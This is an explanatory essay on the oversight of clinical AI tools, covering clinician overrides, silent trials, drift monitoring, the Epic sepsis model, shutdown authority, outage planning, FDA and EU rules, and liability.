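A doctor's veto can worsen the outcome, although all these measures assume that it improves it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis, while in about 5% they were right and the AI was wrong. The published counts imply that the AI was right in more than 80% of cases and the doctors' final diagnoses were right in only 74%. Experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

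Trials of language models have produced a similar result. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* notes that in two later trials, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but not clearly better than the AI alone.

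These comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's ability, because a person had already collected the facts and written the case. Outside such tests, the AI's accuracy can depend on who operates it. The thyroid review cites an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how harmful each mistake is. Suppose a dosing program makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, and doctors respond as they did in the simulated ward. They would stop about 17 of the unsafe doses and 284 of the safe ones. The veto is worth having if an unsafe dose does more than about 17 times as much harm as replacing a safe dose with the doctor's own choice. For a vasopressor that seems likely, because the doctor's dose will usually be safe too. For a diagnosis, where rejecting a right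 answer can leave a cancer untreated, the veto is much harder to justify if the program is more accurate than the doctor. A hospital could require a second opinion before a doctor rejects the program's finding of cancer, but let any doctor or nurse stop a dangerous dose immediately.

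## Monitoring, updating and switching off

A clinician who overrules a bad recommendation protects one patient. If the same fault affects many patients, someone also has to notice the pattern and decide whether to correct the program or switch it off.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends introducing a tool in stages and moving on only when it has met the requirements of the stage before. With updates and withdrawal added, the life of a program looks like this:

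1. **Silent trial:** the program runs on current patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output.
2. **Supervised launch:** clinicians see the output and can overrule it.
3. **Tracking:** the hospital follows the program's accuracy, its failures and its effects on patients. It decides in advance which results will make it retrain, restrict or withdraw the program.
4. **Update:** the developer or hospital changes the program. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends version control, test criteria set beforehand, documented approval and a way to return to the old version.
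5. **Withdrawal:** the hospital switches the program off and goes back to ordinary care or to a replacement.

### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Some of these infants recover on their own and others need surgery. The program, developed at a Toronto children's hospital, predicts from an ultrasound image which kidneys are obstructed and will need an operation.

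The program's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the training data. The team ran it silently on new patients between August and December 2020, and its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The program flagged all 523 kidney scans as obstructed.

The model performed poorly on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while the training images were JPEGs. The researchers first suspected differences between the patients, since the new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised it to 0.85. After retraining, the AUC was 0.91 on a second group of silent-trial patients.

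Fortunately, no doctor was relying on the result, since a doctor has no reason to check a file format. A hospital that tracked only missed cases could also have missed the failure, because a program that flags every kidney never misses an obstruction and so has a sensitivity of 100%.

NHS hospitals have used the same approach. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a program that first ran in shadow mode. The team used the results to choose the program's settings and prepare its safety case. But a shadow-mode trial cannot show how staff will respond to the output.

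### A drift check with numbers

In Toronto, the true answer for each kidney was whether the child eventually had surgery. Doctors usually follow these infants with ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, so a hospital could wait a long time to learn that the program was wrong. Breast screening has a similar delay, because interval cancers may take two years to appear.

A hospital can find out much sooner whether its incoming data have changed. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each group before and after:

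index = the sum, over all groups, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here is the index for the make of ultrasound machine, calculated from the Toronto team's published counts:

| Machine | Training data | Silent trial | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 60.5% | 23.2% | 0.36 |
| Toshiba | 31.5% | 53.2% | 0.11 |
| All others | 8.0% | 23.6% | 0.17 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.64 |

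A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so a result of 0.64 would have been a good reason to investigate.

But the index measures the size of a change in the data, not the harm it does. Both tests used the same scans, so the mix of machines was the same when the AUC was 0.50 as when it was 0.85. Someone who saw the 0.64 might have spent weeks comparing Philips and Toshiba images before checking the file format.

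Counting how many scans the program flagged would have exposed this fault faster. Judging by the published accuracy figures, it flagged about 38% of the scans in its original test. If that is the normal share, the chance of it flagging ten infants in a row is about 1 in 16,000. Counting flags can be done without knowing the patients' diagnoses, but it misses faults where the program flags the usual number of patients but the wrong ones.

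Checks also have to cover each hospital, generation of equipment and group of patients separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can remain accurate overall while it gets worse for one of these.

### When a correct alert looks false

The outcome in sepsis becomes clear within hours or days, but a good alert can change it. Suppose 40 patients are heading for sepsis, and a program flags 100 patients, including 25 of those 40. In one hospital, nobody acts on the alerts. In another, staff treat ten of the 25 early enough to prevent the organ damage that the standard definition of sepsis requires.

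| | Nobody acts | Staff prevent ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 25 | 15 |
| Alerts not followed by sepsis | 75 | 85 |
| Sepsis without an alert | 15 | 15 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 25% | 15% |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 63% | 50% |

Both hospitals use the same program, and the second has ten fewer cases of sepsis, yet its monitoring report looks worse. If the second hospital retrains the program on these records, the program may learn that patients like those ten are at low risk. This is the same error as in the pneumonia program that treated asthma as protective.

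Treatment can also make a program look better than it is. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture, such as a blood sample to grow bacteria from, and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the alert counts as a correct prediction. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated isn't counted as having it.

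Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the overall rate of sepsis after the launch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Hospitals can also ask doctors to review a sample of records without seeing the alerts. The cleanest method is to withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, but this is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

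Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, a University of Michigan study found that the model missed most sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 for later tests elsewhere.

Wong and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2021 study, say one likely reason is that the model uses antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor little new information. The rise can still improve the model's measured performance, because the patient has not yet met the formal definition of sepsis.

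According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, with the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Original model | Version 2 |
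|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, though about three quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off, and nobody could have known this from the software alone.

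The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score during the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition during that period. Counting them, the model would catch about 42% of cases there.

All four sites had trained the model on their own records, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study also did not measure whether version 2 reduces deaths.

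Many hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after version 2 came out, and no outside authority had made those organisations stop using the first version.

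### How many hospitals check

MedTech Dive reported on a study in which 61% of the US hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them for accuracy. The study included a call for hospitals to test models on their own data. In a national survey a year later, 82% of hospitals with such models said they checked the accuracy of at least some of them, and 71% checked all or most. About 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

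Another 18% of hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models after launch. The percentages also don't measure how thorough the checks were or whether anyone acted on the results. A hospital can answer yes whether it compares one month's alerts with diagnoses or reviews its models every week.

Published accounts of deployments are less favourable. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Almost all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the program after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but this goes further than the evidence, because some of the hospitals may have had an arrangement that the researchers did not describe. The finding is also compatible with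 the survey, since an IT department can track a program's accuracy without asking clinicians about its errors.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist to two earlier NHS deployments. When the programs went live, data protection and purchasing were fairly complete, but local testing, staff preparation, monitoring and rules for stopping were less so. This is understandable, because a hospital needs the first two to sign a contract but can launch a program without the rest.

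American hospitals now have somewhat more encouragement to monitor their AI systems. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI that covers safety monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, announced in November that it had an FDA contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and has begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for medical devices. The evaluation is still only planned, and ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, did not give a timetable or name any hospitals. Measuring the same device at many hospitals could reveal a weakness like the Epic model's much sooner than one university's research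 project.

### Who may switch a program off

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide before they introduce a tool who has the authority to stop it. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might divide them like this:

| Decision | Who takes it | Possible trigger |
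|---|---|---|
| Ignore one alert | The nurse or doctor treating the patient | The alert conflicts with the patient's condition |
| Suspend the program on a ward | The senior nurse or doctor on duty | No scores for an hour, or two similar dangerous errors in a day |
| Suspend it everywhere | A named safety lead, reachable at night | The share of patients flagged goes outside set limits |
| Restart it | A small committee | Staff have found the cause and tested the correction on recent patients |

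In this arrangement, many people can stop the program but few can restart it. This suits an alert that ordinary care can replace. If patients depend on a program from minute to minute, whoever stops it must also start the fallback.

Statistical triggers can stop a program unnecessarily. If a hospital checks one figure every week, and each check has a 5% probability of falling outside the limits by chance alone, the hospital has a 93% probability of at least one false stop in a year. Widening the limits to reduce the weekly probability to 0.3% lowers the yearly probability to about 14%.

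Wide limits take longer to detect a real decline. Suppose that 25% of alerts are normally correct, and the hospital sets its lower limit three standard errors below that:

lower limit = 0.25 − 3 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / number of alerts)

After 170 alerts, which take more than eight weeks at 20 a week, the limit is 15%. If the true share has fallen to 15%, the hospital has only an even chance of noticing by then. Such statistics are suitable for gradual drift, but a single confirmed error that could kill someone should be enough to suspend the program while staff investigate.

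### When the computers fail

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Hospitals postponed operations and appointments, and some staff went back to paper. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later examined internet scans of some 2,200 American hospitals and found signs of disruption at about a third. More than 200 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care, such as access to health records and monitoring of unborn babies. Most services returned within six hours, but some took more than two days.

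The scans did not measure harm to patients and could not confirm that every affected hospital used CrowdStrike's software, and the company disputed the findings. Still, the failure shows a weakness in the usual plan for an AI outage, in which staff take over with the tools they had before. A doctor who takes over from a sepsis program needs the same electronic record and laboratory results as the program, so one fault can leave both without the data they need.

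A better plan assumes that the records are unavailable too. Nurses can check vital signs at fixed times against a printed sepsis chart, and laboratories can telephone urgent results. Radiologists can read X-rays on the scanner's own screen in order of arrival, and the doctor who ordered the scan can move an urgent patient forward. Staff need to practise all of this before an emergency.

An outage can affect care even after the computers restart. Suppose that AI clears 100 of a hospital's 500 daily X-rays and the radiologists can read 420 a day, 20 more than they normally have to. A two-day outage leaves 160 X-rays unread. Once the AI is back, the radiologists can read 20 extra a day, so the backlog takes another eight days to clear. A sepsis program would also restart without the measurements that nurses had written on paper, and could treat the gap as a lack of warning signs. Staff should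 enter those measurements before anyone relies on the scores.

CrowdStrike's update reached customers' computers at almost the same time. A hospital can limit the damage from a bad AI update by installing each update on one ward first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

### What the FDA and the EU require

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a poor fit for models that need regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress therefore created the option of a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

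1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each new version must achieve
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, a plan for a sepsis program could allow retraining on a new hospital's records if the new version still catches at least 80% of cases in a separate group of patients. The plan would not cover extending the program from adults to children.

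These plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes, but they offer less protection when the program stays the same and the hospital changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists new patients, new equipment, new treatment habits and new coding systems among the things that can change how an unmodified model behaves. Many programs also fall outside the FDA's oversight. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the agency is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices but oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

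The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs certification by an outside body. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk.

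Article 15 requires the system to be robust and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve this, which leaves much of the choice to the manufacturer. A stop button is enough for a program that sorts X-rays, but not for one that delivers insulin.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and manufacturers that planned around the original date may therefore be working to a deadline that is up to a year too early.

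### Evidence on authorised devices

FDA authorisation does not usually mean that anyone has tested whether patients do better with the device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of each:

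| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| With a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The search could have missed trials in other registries and papers that did not name the product. Some devices do minor tasks, such as making a scan less grainy, that don't warrant a trial measuring deaths. But even if the true number of tested devices were ten times as high, about 98% would have no such test. A hospital therefore usually cannot learn from published trials whether a device helps or harms patients, and its own monitoring may provide the first evidence.

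A 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, the kind of fault that led to the recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before launch had missed problems that users soon found. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial, but neither had most of the others, so this alone does not show that trials prevent recalls.

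Recall figures depend on someone noticing the fault. People notice a glucose reading that doesn't match a patient's symptoms, but they may never complain about a program that misses slightly more cancers than it used to. A device with no recalls may therefore be safe, or nobody may have checked it.

### Who answers for a failure

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. The law applies, but hospitals and companies often don't make clear who must test, monitor and correct a program. Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, hospital management and government oversight. The 2026 dispute in the United States has mostly concerned legal liability.

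The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, published a framework in the autumn that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can shift the cost of a claim from the software company to its customer.

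In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patalthough the doctor used it as intended. According to Bettelheim and Owens, it also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits. Under its proposal, a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that other groups of care providers have pressed the FDA to make developers responsible for devices based on generative AI. These groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

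These groups have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that a doctor often can't check what the program did. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Existing contracts can still protect developers from liability. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a program that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told them that courts around the country are now concluding that the companies behind AI systems are responsible for what the systems do.

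One sensible way to assign responsibility for a failure is to ask who could have prevented it. Suppose a hospital had bought the Toronto kidney program and later changed its image format. The doctor could not have known that this mattered. The developer could have made the program reject unfamiliar files, and the hospital could have repeated the silent trial after the change. With the first Epic model, the developer chose antibiotics as an input, but each hospital could have compared the alerts with its own patients' diagnoses. In both cases, most of the responsibility would fall on the developer and the hospital, and little on the doctor who received the output.

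Protecting doctors from all liability would go too far, because a doctor who approves an obviously dangerous dose without reading it has also failed the patient. Putting more liability on hospitals may give them a reason not to monitor, because monitoring produces records of every decline in accuracy, which a patient's lawyer can use in court. Legislators could reduce this incentive by making failure to monitor itself a ground for liability.
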